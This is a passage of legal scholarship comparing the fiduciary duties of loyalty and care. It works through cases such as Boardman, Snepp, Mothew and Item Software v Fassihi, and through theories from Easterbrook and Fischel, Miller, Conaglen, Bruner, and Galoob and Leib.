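### A remedy that makes people ask first

Easterbrook and Fischel prefer an explanation they also suggested for the hotel lease, that a harsh rule pushes people to negotiate. Their main example is again Frank Snepp, the former CIA officer who skipped the agency's review of his book. He had already received about $60,000 in advances, according to the US Supreme Court's *Snepp v. United States*. An appeal court would have left the government to prove its losses. MTSU's *Snepp v. United States* explains that this might have forced the government to reveal more secrets. The Supreme Court ruled against Snepp by six votes to three and took the profits instead.

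Easterbrook and Fischel think the parties needed two contracts. The first gave Snepp his job and required him to submit his writing. The second would have settled what he could publish. They admit that it sounds strange for them to praise a remedy for promoting negotiation, since they define fiduciary relationships by the high cost of negotiating the details. They answer that nobody could list what Snepp might safely write years later when the CIA hired him, but once he had a manuscript, the two sides could go through it page by page.

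Snepp's case is weaker evidence than Easterbrook and Fischel need. They present it as an ordinary contract case in which a court ordered disgorgement, to show that the remedy is not limited to fiduciary cases. But the US Supreme Court held that Snepp had breached "a fiduciary obligation", so a categorical theorist can cite the case too. Easterbrook and Fischel would presumably answer that the label added nothing to his written promise, but someone who doubts their theory has no reason to agree.

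Contractarians can explain the bribe cases better. English and American courts make employees hand over bribes even when the employer has lost nothing, and a British judge, Lord Oaksey, said he saw no difficulty in implying such a duty. Easterbrook and Fischel agree. An applicant who told an employer that he hoped to take bribes and keep them would not get the job, so the hypothetical bargain plainly includes a promise to hand them over. A contractarian can therefore explain disgorgement without a loss, at least where the payment is meant to turn the employee against the employer.

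Nobody paid Boardman to act against the trust, and it is less clear what he and the beneficiaries would have agreed to in a hypothetical bargain. In January 1957 his proposal was as concrete as Snepp's manuscript, so the beneficiaries could have considered it. John stood to receive five-eighteenths of the trust's gain, or about £13,000, and would have gained nothing if Boardman had dropped the bid. He might have tried to bargain for more, but refusing outright would have been foolish. The hypothetical bargain therefore seems to permit the purchase, perhaps with a larger share of the profit for the trust.

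English courts make fiduciaries give up profits made in breach of duty, even if they would have made the same profits without the breach. Blackstone Chambers' *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025) describes a case in which three people whom a firm had appointed to pursue a business opportunity pursued it for themselves. They made about $170 million and had to hand it over, less 25 per cent for their work. They asked the UK Supreme Court to change the rule, and it unanimously declined. 4 New Square's *The no-profit rule and but-for causation* (2025) adds that it makes no difference whether the principal would have consented if asked.

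That is awkward for a theory that fills gaps with what the parties would have agreed to. Its defenders can reply that the parties would have wanted a rule that stops fiduciaries from arguing that their principals would have consented, because such arguments are expensive and easy to invent. If so, the rule is a term about evidence. The reply is plausible for a solicitor whose client is easy to reach. But Boardman had to deal with a trustee who could not understand him, another who misunderstood him, and several beneficiaries, so the negotiation that the remedy encourages would have been fairly expensive for him.

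### How much of the profit counts

A court that orders disgorgement still has to decide what the profit is. Easterbrook and Fischel discuss James MacDonald, who chaired Realty Income Trust, an American property investment company. He bought 9,600 of its shares on inside information in December 1975 and sold them in early 1977. According to the First Circuit's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Macdonald* (1983), the trial court ordered him to give up his whole profit of $53,012, or $5.52 a share. Easterbrook and Fischel report that he sold at about $10, so he would have paid about $4.50.

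A majority of the First Circuit found that figure too high and told the lower court to use the share price "a reasonable time after public dissemination of the inside information". Once the news was out, MacDonald could have bought the shares lawfully, and his later gains came from taking an ordinary investment risk. If the price had settled at $5.50, for example, his unlawful gain would have been about $1 a share, or $9,600 in total.

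Easterbrook and Fischel approve of this measure because it resembles contract law, which values a broken promise at the price of a substitute on the open market. They concede that it may be too lenient, since insiders often escape detection, but they think it is the right sum to multiply to account for that. If the chance of detection were one in three, the penalty in the example would triple to $28,800, still well below what MacDonald made.

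The same approach would have let Boardman keep much of his profit. Some of it came from the trading accounts he saw while representing the trust, but some came from two years of skilful negotiation and from selling factories that the old board had kept. The English courts started with the whole profit and accounted for his skill through the allowance. But MacDonald's case is only a limited guide, because a regulator brought it under securities fraud law. It shows that courts can limit disgorgement to the gain a wrong caused, but not that the duty of loyalty requires an agent to give up only that gain.

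### Profits from a borrowed power

Categorical theorists start by asking whose power the fiduciary was using. In *Justifying Fiduciary Duties*, Miller treats fiduciary power as a form of authority that comes from the legal capacity of the beneficiary, or of a benefactor such as Charles Phipps. The duty of loyalty protects the beneficiary's exclusive claim to that power. If the power is her means of getting things done, one can readily argue that whatever the fiduciary earns by using it is also hers.

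Suppose a neighbour has the keys to your holiday cottage and rents it out for a week. You would have left it empty, and he returns it cleaner than he found it. Most people would still say that the rent belongs to you, perhaps after paying him for his trouble. Miller's account treats Boardman's proxies, and the access he had to the company as the trust's solicitor, rather like those keys, and the allowance is payment for his trouble.

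Easterbrook and Fischel call the theory that fiduciary law prevents unjust enrichment perfectly circular, because it requires a fiduciary to give back what justly belongs to somebody else without specifying what that is. Miller's similar theory avoids this circularity because an "exclusive claim" does not mean only that nobody else may profit. His reason for the claim is that the fiduciary has no authority over the beneficiary's affairs except what came from her or her benefactor, and that would be true whatever the law said about profits.

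The account also separates loyalty from care. The trustee who buys a building plot without a valuation uses the daughter's power badly, but for her, while the trustee who sells her his own plot uses it for himself. However bad the first trustee's judgment is, it never amounts to what the second did, so the two breaches differ in kind, which the degree view denies. Miller notes that it is uncertain whether the duty of care is a fiduciary duty at all.

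It is less clear that Miller's theory covers Boardman's whole profit. The trust supplied the proxies to vote 8,000 shares, but he and Tom risked £94,500 that did not come from it. A theory of borrowed power needs a way to determine how much of a profit came from the power when the fiduciary also contributed his own money and skill. Easterbrook and Fischel make a similar objection to every theory based on power and discretion, asking what kind of power is meant, in what circumstances and with what consequences.

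### Crediting the profit to the principal

Lionel Smith (not the Smith who proposed the critical resource theory) explains the no-profit rule as a rule of attribution. A trustee who pays to mend the roof of a trust house can charge the cost to the trust, and he credits any rent he collects to the trust. Neither entry implies that he did anything wrong. Smith treats an unauthorised profit from the role as another credit to the trust. Middleton and Graves (2025), in *No causation defence for self interested fiduciaries*, describe the English rule similarly, saying that the law treats the profit as if it belonged to the principal.

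This explains why the money goes to the beneficiary better than deterrence does, because a fine paid to the government would deter a dishonest solicitor just as well. It also explains why the beneficiary doesn't have to show a loss, just as rent from trust property belongs to the trust whether or not the trust has lost anything.

Wilberforce's reasoning at the trial gives it some support. He called Boardman and Tom self-appointed agents for the trustees and, as Hicks shows, treated their first offer for the shares as made for the trust. The two men had also told shareholders by letter that they represented the trust's holding. But when a lawyer asked Fox how he would have reacted if they had bought the shares as the trustees' agents, he answered, "They were not doing it for the trustees; that was the whole point."

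One difficulty with Fox's answer is that the rule credits the principal with gains but leaves the agent with losses, which ordinary bookkeeping would not do. The trustee who mends the roof passes on his costs as well as his receipts. But if Lester & Harris had collapsed, Boardman and Tom would have lost up to £94,500, and the trust would have owed them nothing. The allowance partly corrects this, since it can reward a fiduciary for risking his own capital, but it is available only when there is a profit to share.

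Attribution would establish a sharp difference from care, because a rule about who owns a profit does not belong on a scale of breaches. But it may not help a defender of the categorical view. If Boardman merely had money that belonged to the trust, he was not disloyal, and the case no longer shows what is special about disloyalty. The Supreme Court's judges have not settled the matter. Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners GP Ltd* (2025) lists, among the issues in that appeal, whether accounting for profits is a duty in itself or a remedy for some other breach. Mondaq's *Supreme Court confirms fiduciary must account even for profits* reports that all seven judges agreed on the result, but three disagreed with the reasoning.

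### Keeping temptation away from other duties

Matthew Conaglen's *Fiduciary Loyalty* (2010) argues that fiduciary duties protect the proper performance of non-fiduciary duties. A solicitor, for example, owes his client competent advice, as any professional does. The rules against conflicts and unauthorised profits protect that advice by removing temptations that might distort it. Conaglen, whom Miller quotes, holds that these two rules apply only to fiduciaries, while others can also owe a duty of care, much as in the critical resource theory.

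On this account, Boardman was liable because his bid gave him a reason to advise the trustees badly, whether or not he did. The duty of care applies directly to the advice, while the duty of loyalty applies to the circumstances in which he gives it. Similarly, a pilot has to fly well and stay sober before a flight, and one who drinks and then lands perfectly has still broken the second rule.

Conaglen thus shows that the duties have different content and that one exists to support the other, but not that they have different ultimate purposes. If loyalty matters because conflicted people tend to do their jobs badly, then both duties aim to prevent the same losses, and Easterbrook and Fischel could accept nearly all of his account. His explanation is also close to Cooter and Freedman's and shares part of its problem. Taking away a profit removes the temptation only if the fiduciary expects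 to be caught, and an allowance of 60 per cent would leave much of the temptation in place.

Of these three explanations, Miller's makes the best case for a difference in kind that goes beyond the content of the duties. It gives loyalty a justification that care lacks, whereas Conaglen's allows both duties to have the same justification, and Smith's attribution rule may not be about loyalty at all. Every theory of the case, including Miller's, needs a better account of how much profit a borrowed power produces.

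### A rule that ignores motive

None of these theories depends on Boardman having had a bad motive. Cooter and Freedman leave motive out because it is hard to prove. Miller and Lionel Smith ask whose power or profit it was, and motive doesn't affect the answer. Conaglen is concerned with temptation, which an honest person can also face. The law likewise requires agents to account for their profit whether they bought the shares to rescue the trust or to enrich themselves secretly.

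The allowance does not clearly depend on motive either. In a passage that *Vanida Walker v Ekkachai Somboonsarn* takes from *Rukhadze*, Lord Briggs describes it as compensation for the fiduciary's "devotion of work and skill", and perhaps for putting his own capital at risk. A dishonest agent can supply all of these. Courts may well be more generous to honest agents in practice, but comparing Boardman's possible 60 per cent with the 25 per cent in *Rukhadze* is too little evidence to show it.

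The no-profit rule is stricter than the duty of care in this respect. A trustee who took proper precautions can defend against a charge of carelessness even if the investment failed, but only informed consent would have protected Boardman. Anyone who thinks that disloyalty requires a bad motive must say either that his case was wrongly decided or that the courts took his profit for some reason other than disloyalty. The second option is easier to reconcile with *Mothew*, a later English case about a solicitor's honest mistake.

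The two legal duties can therefore differ in kind without one being about bad intent and the other about poor ability. Boardman was trying to help the trust as well as himself, and he was very good at it. If he had been an AI system, he might well have passed a test of whether he was trying to do what his principal wanted, and he would certainly have passed a test of capability. But he lacked permission, and neither test would have detected that.

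## The solicitor who made an honest mistake

The courts took Boardman's profit although he was honest and good at his job. Thirty years later, in *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1996), the English Court of Appeal held that a solicitor who was honest but careless had not been disloyal. The judgment is probably the clearest statement in English law that loyalty and competence are separate.

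### A second mortgage for £3,350

In August 1988 the solicitor, Mothew, acted for Mr and Mrs Towers, who were buying a house in Romford for £73,000. As was usual, he also acted for their mortgage lender, a building society whose rights later passed to Bristol and West. The society offered to lend £59,000, provided the couple paid the other £14,000 without borrowing and were not arranging a second mortgage.

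The couple meant to raise the £14,000 by selling their old house. But they owed Barclays Bank money secured on that house, and the bank agreed to leave £3,350 of the debt outstanding and secure it on the new one. Mothew knew this because he had given the bank an undertaking about the title deeds. But on 2 August he told the society that, to the best of his knowledge and belief, the couple were providing the balance without further borrowing, and that the society's conditions had been or would be met. Either he did not realise that he had to report an old debt, or he had forgotten about it.

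The couple defaulted after a few small repayments. House prices had fallen sharply by February 1991, when the society sold the house for a little under £53,000. The sale left the society about £6,000 short, ignoring interest and the repayments. Mothew admitted negligence and breach of contract. The society did not accuse him of bad faith, and alleged only that he "knew or ought to have known" that his statements were untrue.

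Mothew argued that the society would have made the loan anyway. The Barclays debt was small and old, and when he later asked the society to consent to the registration of the bank's mortgage, it agreed, though it may not have realised that the mortgage dated from the purchase. If he was right, a claim for negligence might bring the society little or nothing. The society therefore relied on equity, the body of rules that governs trusts and fiduciaries, and argued that an equitable claim would succeed even if it would have made the loan knowing the facts. Two lower courts agreed and awarded it the whole loan, less what it had received from the sale.

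The Court of Appeal reversed that award. According to Estates Gazette's *Bristol & West Building Society v Mothew (t/a Stapely & Co)*, the court held that a client who complains of missing advice has to prove that it would have acted differently with the advice, while a client who complains of false information has to prove only that it relied on the information. The society had proved reliance, but not how much of its loss, if any, came from Mothew's negligence, so the case went back to the High Court for an assessment. Barclays' mortgage ranked behind the society's and did not reduce what the society received from the sale. Much of the loss may therefore have come from the housing market, although a lender might also have seen the old debt as a sign that the couple were short of money.

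### A servant's incompetent best

Lord Justice Millett, who gave the leading judgment, wanted to keep the term "fiduciary duty" for duties that only fiduciaries owe and whose breach has its own legal consequences. This covers loyalty but excludes a trustee's duty to use skill and care, which the critical resource theory later excluded too. *Mothew (T/a Stapley and Co) v Bristol and West Building Society*, a digest of the case, quotes his list of what loyalty includes. A fiduciary must act in good faith, make no profit from the role, avoid conflicts between duty and interest, and not act for his own or anybody else's benefit without informed consent. Competence is not on the list, and Millett wrote that a servant who "loyally does his incompetent best for his master" is not unfaithful.

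Mothew had two clients whose interests could conflict, and his report helped the couple at the society's expense. Millett held that a fiduciary in this position must act in good faith towards both clients, and that a breach of this duty need not be dishonest but must be intentional. Mothew had not deliberately preferred one client to the other. At most, his negligence had that "unintended effect", according to Estates Gazette's summary. In a similar claim in 2001, another judge required proof that the solicitor had withheld information "intentionally and consciously".

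This requirement of intention applies to the duty of good faith but not to everything on Millett's list. Boardman would still be liable under the no-profit rule. A good motive also does not excuse a solicitor who chooses to do the wrong thing. The Law Society of Western Australia (2023) describes two solicitors who had only the best intentions towards clients in a difficult position but still breached their fiduciary duty and were liable to compensate them. Unlike these solicitors and Boardman, Mothew never decided to do the thing the building society complained of.

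One part of Millett's judgment slightly blurs the separation between loyalty and care. He wrote that a fiduciary must "take care" not to end up where he cannot serve one client without failing another, and that being unable to satisfy both is no excuse. A solicitor could presumably be disloyal under that rule by carelessly failing to notice the conflict until it was too late.

Honest mistakes can also concern what the client has agreed to. Estates Gazette's *Birmingham Midshires Building Society v Infields (a firm)* describes a borrower who applied for a loan to buy a flat and falsely said that he would live there. The solicitor, who acted for both borrower and lender, carelessly but honestly assumed that the lender had consented to the borrower letting the flat. Such a solicitor may know that he is not mentioning the letting to the lender, but he does not think he is hiding it. If disloyalty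 requires deliberately concealing something from a client, his mistake looks like a breach only of the duty of care.

A defender of the degree view can accept the decision in *Mothew* without accepting Millett's reasons. Suppose a lender makes 10,000 loans, solicitors make a slip like Mothew's in one file in 100, and a fifth of the loans fail in a property crash, losing £6,000 each. The lender loses £12 million. If slips are as common among the bad loans as among the good ones, the rule the lender in *Mothew* argued for would make solicitors pay £120,000 of that, even where the lender would have lent anyway. This would be an odd form of insurance against falling house prices, because it would cover only the one bad loan in 100 where the solicitor happened to make a slip. The lender would pay for this cover through higher legal fees, so it probably would not have bargained for it.

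Millett's reasoning implies, as this bargain does not, that honest incompetence is never disloyalty, whether it costs the client £6,000 or £6 million. A defender of the degree view could rank breaches by temptation instead of loss, but Mothew, like Carol with her bad supply contract, was not tempted at all.

### Where care counts as a fiduciary duty

Millett's classification is common outside the United States. Bruner, in *Is the Corporate Director's Duty of Care a "Fiduciary" Duty?*, reports that British, Australian and Canadian law generally treat loyalty as fiduciary and care as an ordinary duty. The UK's Companies Act 2006 makes all the directors' duties it lists, except the duty of care, skill and diligence, enforceable in the same way as other fiduciary duties. Millett borrowed from a Canadian judge who thought it "a perversion of words" to call simple carelessness a breach of fiduciary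 duty, and from an Australian judge who said that a director's duty of care has nothing to do with the company's vulnerability. In *Breach of fiduciary duty*, the Australian judge O'Sullivan (2026) likewise approaches breach mainly through the rules against conflicts and unauthorised profits.

Not everyone in these countries agrees. The English legal scholar Peter Birks endorsed the result in *Mothew* but thought care was "the very heart of the trustee's obligation". Miller, who defends the theory of borrowed power, sees a plausible case for a distinctively fiduciary duty of care, but thinks Canadian law is too inconsistent to support a general one.

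American company law and partnership law call both duties fiduciary, but the 2006 *Restatement* of agency law calls loyalty a fiduciary duty and puts care among the "duties of performance". Bruner infers that Americans could have chosen a different label for company directors' duty of care.

In Delaware, the choice affected what each side had to prove. In *Cede v. Technicolor*, a dispute over the sale of the film company Technicolor, a trial judge held that shareholders who complained of the directors' carelessness had to prove that it had caused a loss. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed in 1993. It held that once the shareholders had shown carelessness, the directors had to prove that the sale was entirely fair, which is the test for conflicts of interest. The directors eventually did so. The shareholders did not have to prove that the carelessness had caused a loss, and Mothew's lender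 sought much the same exemption three years later without success.

Bruner finds it hard to imagine the Delaware court reaching this result if it had not already called care a fiduciary duty. The court described care and loyalty as the traditional marks of a fiduciary, then let a breach of either rebut the business judgment rule, which gave both breaches the same consequences. That is a fair reading of the court's argument, though a court that wanted to help shareholders could have shifted the burden of proof for other reasons, such as the directors' better access to the evidence.

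### Does the label help the contractarians?

Bruner thinks the American label also strengthens the contractarian case. If care and loyalty are two versions of one fiduciary duty, and companies can waive liability for carelessness, it seems arbitrary to stop them from waiving liability for disloyalty. And if both duties only fill gaps in a contract, a disloyal director deserves no more blame than anyone else who breaks a contract.

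Bruner relies partly on the legal scholar Douglas Branson, who attended an American Law Institute meeting in May 1986. By Branson's account, Easterbrook argued there that a draft rule should be read as letting a company's charter exempt its directors from all or part of the duty of loyalty. The first waivers for carelessness appeared at about the same time. Branson saw the contractarians' denial that the duties differ in kind as a way to extend this new freedom from care to loyalty. Bruner fears that if they succeed, courts will enforce loyalty too weakly, just as the same confusion has at times led them to enforce care too strictly.

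Bruner is more convincing on how people use the label "fiduciary" in argument than on whether their arguments depend on it. Easterbrook and Fischel say that both breaches are agency costs, which would be as true or false in London as in Delaware. English law even supports half of the contract claim, since Mothew owed his duty of care under his contract with the society. The label probably matters most when legislators draft statutes. Delaware's law on LLCs lets an agreement eliminate "fiduciary duties", a term that covers both loyalty and care. If care were called something else, it would be harder to write such a clause without thinking about loyalty, but the change would not refute anyone who thinks both duties should go.

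Even so, Bruner does not insist that Americans rename the duty of care. He would find the case for a different name strong if the duty had not been named yet. But after decades of hearing that care is a fiduciary duty, business people might take a new name to mean that the duty matters less, and become less careful. The word "fiduciary" has some moral force, which may influence a director even when she has no reason to fear a lawsuit. Bruner also acknowledges that some Commonwealth scholars doubt whether remedies divide as neatly as Millett suggested.

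His other reason is that Delaware can get most of the benefit without changing the name. He proposes a statute that would bar damages for carelessness by directors but preserve them for disloyalty. Courts might then describe the duty of care in more demanding terms, because directors would no longer risk ruin for breaching it. Most large companies have already waived damages for carelessness, so the proposal would change less than it seems to.

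The proposal would also draw the line differently from Millett. Bruner's definition of disloyalty covers conflicts of interest, improper benefits, conscious wrongdoing and conscious failure to act. Under it, a solicitor who knew he was neglecting his work might be disloyal, though Mothew would not be.

### Three more solicitors

Suppose three solicitors send a lender the same false report that Mothew sent, and the lender loses £6,000 each time. The first means to check the file for other borrowing but forgets. The second remembers to check, but it is four o'clock on a Friday, so he signs the form without opening the file and goes home. The third usually handles divorces and knows that he does not understand mortgage conditions. He takes the work anyway for the £300 fee, reads every page carefully, but fails to see that the bank's letter matters.

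| View | Forgets to check | Skips the check to go home | Takes work he knows he can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree view | A breach of care with little or no conflict of interest | An agency cost, like taking £50 | An agency cost, with the fee as the gain |
| Millett's test | Careless | Probably only careless | Careless in the report; unclear when he took the job |
| Brooks's economic definition | Careless | Disloyal | Disloyal if he expected to do the work badly |
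| Bruner's definition | Careless | Disloyal, if a court can prove what he knew | Possibly disloyal |
| Miller's borrowed power | Careless | Careless | Careless, unless he kept the job to serve himself |

Everyone can agree that if the first solicitor never thought of keeping a checklist, he was still doing his best, though incompetently. That holds even if a bigger penalty might have led him to keep one, just as a bonus might have led Carol to take a course.

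Millett's remark about the servant does not settle whether the second solicitor was disloyal. The solicitor was not doing his best, and Millett was contrasting disloyalty with incompetence, not discussing a competent man who could not be bothered. The solicitor intended to skip the check, but he did not intend to favour the couple or to hide a debt he had not read about. He passes if the test is whether he knowingly withheld something from the lender, but fails if it is whether he put the lender's interests first that afternoon, for the same reason that shirking is disloyal on Brooks's definition.

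Whether he is disloyal could depend on how he charges for his time. Suppose the check takes an hour and he bills £50 an hour. If he charges for the hour he spent at home, he has taken £50 by deception, and almost anyone would call that disloyal. If he works for a fixed fee, he has saved himself an hour, as Ann did, at the same cost to the lender. A categorical theorist can point to the lie on the bill, but the fixed-fee solicitor has also misled the lender, by sending a report that looks as if he did the check. If he had written "I have not read the file" at the top, he would have been just as lazy, but the lender could have sent the form back. Perhaps he is disloyal because he concealed what he did, and his wish to go home matters less than it first seems.

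It is also hard to condemn the second solicitor for laziness alone. Every solicitor stops checking at some point, and most would rather be at home than read a file a third time. Going home after two readings is not disloyal, because a reasonable solicitor would not read the file again. We can say that this solicitor put his own comfort ahead of the client only if we know how much work he owed the client, and the duty of care sets that standard. The two duties may still differ in kind, but in this case we cannot apply the duty of loyalty without the duty of care.

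The third solicitor fits Millett's description almost exactly. When he wrote the report, he was trying to serve the lender but doing it badly. If he was disloyal, it was because he took the job, or because he kept it without admitting that he wasn't competent to do it. Taking the job is technically hard to call disloyal, since a solicitor does not owe loyalty to somebody who is not yet his client. Pretending to be competent to get hired looks more like ordinary deception than a breach of fiduciary duty.

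Keeping the job is a stronger candidate for a breach of loyalty. Once he has the client, his interest in the fee conflicts with the client's interest in finding somebody better. But every paid fiduciary has some interest in not being replaced, and if that were enough, any solicitor who knew of a more capable colleague would be disloyal. The conflict must become serious enough to be disloyal at some point between mild self-doubt and certainty that he will fail. A solicitor who thinks he has a 95 per cent chance of doing the work properly may surely accept it, and one who puts the chance at 10 per cent should not. Where to draw the line between them is a question of degree, and even a theorist who holds that loyalty differs from care in kind has to answer it.

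The best reply is that the third solicitor committed two breaches. He was disloyal when he put his fee before the client, and incompetent when he misread the letter. This keeps the two duties distinct, and a court could in principle make him give up the £300 for the disloyalty and pay damages for the incompetence. It cannot divide the £6,000 between the two breaches, because either admitting his ignorance or understanding the letter would probably have prevented the whole mistake.

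## The director who gave advice for the wrong reason

Mothew was trying to serve his client when he told it something false. Fassihi, a company director, gave his company advice that may well have been sound, but he was trying to take its main contract for himself. If loyalty depends only on what a fiduciary does, Fassihi's advice was not disloyal. If it also depends on why he does it, the advice could be disloyal even though another director could have given the same advice loyally.

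### Hard bargaining at Item Software

Item Software was a small English company that mainly sold programs written by another firm, Isograph. In November 1998 its managing director, Dehghani, decided to renegotiate the terms of their contract. Fassihi, the sales and marketing director, urged him to drive a hard bargain. Meanwhile, Fassihi secretly proposed to Isograph that an independent company should market its programs, and pressed it to drop Item. The talks failed and Isograph ended the contract, but did not award it to Fassihi. Item dismissed him and sued him for its lost profits.

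In *Item Software (UK) Ltd v Fassihi and Others*, which the High Court decided in December 2002, Item alleged that Fassihi had recommended hard bargaining only to wreck the talks. According to Galoob and Leib, the judge found the advice defensible, and it had not influenced Dehghani. That was a problem for Item, because a court awards compensation only for losses that a breach of duty caused. Fassihi's silence was easier to connect to the loss. If he had admitted that he wanted the contract himself, Dehghani could have settled for worse terms instead of risking the whole contract.

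The Court of Appeal held in 2004 that Fassihi should have disclosed what he was doing. Galoob and Leib say the court made him liable under a "duty to confess" and not for disloyalty. That reading is hard to reconcile with the passages Briggs (2026) quotes in the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Saxon Woods Investments Limited and others (Respondents) v Costa (Appellant)*. There, Lady Justice Arden refused to recognise a separate duty to disclose misconduct. She relied on a director's duty to act in what he in good faith considers the company's best interests, which she called the duty of loyalty, and she quoted Cardozo's opinion on the hotel lease in support.

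The court therefore treated Fassihi's silence as disloyal, which left open whether his advice was disloyal too. Galoob and Leib think it was, because they see it as part of an attempted betrayal, although a director who recommended the same tactics for Item's sake would have done nothing wrong. They add that the advice would have satisfied an objective duty of care. If they are right, a director can give careful advice disloyally, and the person who hears it may be unable to tell.

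### Keeping a promise by luck

In earlier work, Galoob and Leib argued against the claim that loyalty is a contract term by separating how people behave from their reasons for doing so. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they say that someone conforms to an obligation by doing what it requires, and complies with it by doing so because of the obligation. They call behaviour "accidental compliance" when it matches an obligation that did not properly influence the person's thinking.

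In their example about promises, Abner has promised to pay Barry five dollars on Tuesday. On Tuesday he hands Barry a five-dollar bill, believing that it is Wednesday and that the bill is a one. Abner is unreliable, but he has kept his promise. In their example about loyalty, Tammy is a trustee who has investigated three options and knows that the first is best for her beneficiary and that the other two would do serious harm. She pins up three numbered sheets, throws a dart, hits number one and acts on it. A loyal trustee would have chosen the same option, but Tammy did not act loyally.

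The argument is that loyalty cannot be a kind of contractual duty, even if the contract is imaginary. A person can keep a promise by accident but cannot be loyal by accident, and one kind of obligation reduces to another only if the same things satisfy both.

Some philosophers reject the premise about promises. David Owens, for example, holds that people who do what they promised without regard for the promise have not kept it. Galoob and Leib doubt this, but they say their argument would still hold if he were right, as long as loyalty requires a different and stricter state of mind than promise-keeping does.

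The law's treatment of failed attempts gives them some support. A supplier who tries to break a contract, but delivers on time because his lorry driver ignores him, has not breached it, whereas a fiduciary who tries to betray the principal and fails often has breached the duty of loyalty. American professional rules count a lawyer's attempt to violate them as misconduct, and courts have found company officers and other agents disloyal for schemes that failed. A contractarian could reply that the imagined parties would ban attempts because it is cheaper to stop a scheme early. Galoob and Leib say that anyone who replies this way concedes that a fiduciary's thinking matters more than an ordinary contracting party's. But this concedes less than it seems to, because attempts usually involve conduct, as when Fassihi went to see Isograph to try to take the contract.

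### Ends, motives and deliberation

If luck is not enough for loyalty, somebody has to say what state of mind is. Galoob and Leib compare three answers.

The legal scholar Arthur Laby holds that a fiduciary must adopt the principal's ends as her own. Tammy does not count as loyal on this "adopting" account, but Galoob and Leib think it is too demanding, because a gangster's lawyer would have to adopt his client's criminal aims. They also think it wrongly counts some accidental cases as loyalty. Suppose a trustee shares a beneficiary's aims only because the strict religion they both follow prescribes them. The account would treat him as loyal to her, even though he is loyal to the religion and she only happens to benefit.

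Lionel Smith once took loyalty to be a matter of motive. On this "aiming" account, a fiduciary must act in what he perceives to be the beneficiary's best interests. Smith contrasted loyalty with care, where motive is irrelevant. This would support the categorical view by showing a clear difference in state of mind between the two duties. Galoob and Leib object that it would be unfair to hold people liable for having the wrong motive, since they may not know why they act and may be unable to choose their motives. They also think that a disaffected lawyer can be loyal if she knowingly does what is best for her client, even though she isn't motivated by a desire to help him.

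Galoob and Leib prefer a "shaping" account, on which the beneficiary's interests must shape how the fiduciary deliberates. This account has three conditions. The fiduciary must take the beneficiary's interests into account in her deliberation and give them priority over her own. She must do so because they are the beneficiary's interests, and for no further reason. And she must be disposed to reconsider if those interests change. To explain why the reason matters, Galoob and Leib adapt an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A man rescues his drowning wife rather than a stranger because an impartial moral theory permits husbands to favour their wives. He has had "one thought too many", since it should have been enough that she was his wife.

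Fassihi's advice shows what the willingness to think again adds. Suppose the Isograph contract was worth £200,000 a year to Item, and hard bargaining had an 80 per cent chance of raising that to £300,000 and a 20 per cent chance of losing it all. The average result is £240,000, so an honest director would recommend bargaining hard. If the chance of loss had been 40 per cent, the average would have been £180,000, and an honest director would have told Dehghani to accept the existing terms. If Fassihi wanted the talks to fail, as Item alleged, he would have recommended hard bargaining in both cases, and more eagerly in the second.

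The shaping account is more forgiving than a test of motive. It allows a lawyer to work for money, out of habit or from a sense of duty, provided she gives the client's interests their proper place when she decides what to do. It is less certain that the account is also fairer. Galoob and Leib think people are more likely to know how much something matters to them than why they act. But a stockbroker who earns a higher commission on one fund may sincerely and wrongly believe that only his client's interests count with him. If people can deceive themselves about their motives, they can probably do the same about how much something matters to them.

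### Promising a state of mind

A contractarian could accept everything said so far about loyalty and still deny that it refutes the contract claim. A contract could require a particular state of mind even though most contracts don't, just as a promise to sing in tune is still a promise even though most promises don't require singing.

Galoob and Leib accept that a promise can be about the promisor's intentions, but they think even such a promise can be kept by accident. Annie promises to consider Betty's interests when she makes a big decision. A hypnotist then conditions her to consider the interests of the next person she sees, who happens to be Betty. Annie has kept her promise, but she has not been loyal, because she would have considered the interests of anyone she saw next.

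The example works only because Annie promised so little. If she had promised to consider Betty's interests because they were Betty's, and to keep adjusting her plans as those interests changed, the hypnotised Annie would have broken her promise. Anyone who kept this fuller promise would meet all three conditions of the shaping account. It seems, then, that anyone who kept it by accident would also be loyal by accident, which Galoob and Leib say is impossible.

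They have two further replies. The first is that loyalty always demands this state of mind, while a promise demands it only if someone includes it. That is true, but it concerns what the duty requires and not how it arose, and Klass compared organic produce with leafy greens to warn against confusing the two. Ribstein, for one, already held that people take on a duty of unselfishness by contract. The second reply is that the longer promise would defeat much of the contractarians' purpose. Most of them come from economics, where performance means behaviour, and one either delivers the goods or pays damages. A contract that regulates how Annie deliberates is not much use to a theorist who turned to contracts to avoid discussing deliberation.

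This second reply has force against Easterbrook and Fischel, who claimed to explain what courts do without moral psychology. They could still say that the imagined parties care about a fiduciary's thinking only because of its consequences. If the two levels of risk in the Isograph talks were equally likely, an adviser who always recommended hard bargaining would cost Item £10,000 on average compared with one who assessed the risk. Item would pay up to that much to avoid such an adviser, even if his advice turned out to be right this time. On this reasoning, Fassihi's bad reason imposes an agency cost that can be priced like any other.

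A contractarian might also point out that contract law already requires good faith in performance. Galoob and Leib answer that good faith requires too little to help the contractarian, since Abner, who exploited nobody, satisfies it by luck. And nobody thinks Abner should have been disposed to pay Barry ten dollars if Barry had asked for ten.

### Careful by accident

The argument so far compares loyalty with promising, but the degree view is about loyalty and care. The argument would count against that view only if someone could comply with the duty of care by accident but not with the duty of loyalty.

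In one sense, neither duty can be satisfied by accident, since a trustee who skips the valuation is careless even if the price turns out to be right. Tammy knew which option was best but threw darts to choose between them. A prudent trustee would not do that, so she breached the duty of care as well, and we cannot tell from our disapproval of her which duty we have in mind.

The legal examples have the same weakness. Under the 2006 *Restatement* of agency law, an agent with full discretion over a decision acts in bad faith if she makes it by flipping a coin, even if she could properly have made the same choice after an honest attempt to inform herself. Galoob and Leib treat this as disloyalty, but failing to inform oneself is also the standard example of carelessness. They also rely on *Nine Systems*, a 2014 Delaware case about a media start-up whose refinancing cut some shareholders' stake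 from 26 per cent to 2 per cent. The price was fair because the company was worth close to nothing, but the judge found that the directors had breached their duties by following an unfair process. The valuation was a handwritten sketch, and the controlling group held meetings on the Sabbath and Jewish holidays, when the only independent director could not attend. Galoob and Leib say that the board had no conflict of interest, but the refinancing increased the controlling shareholders' stake, so an ordinary rule against conflicts may explain the result without any theory of how directors should think.

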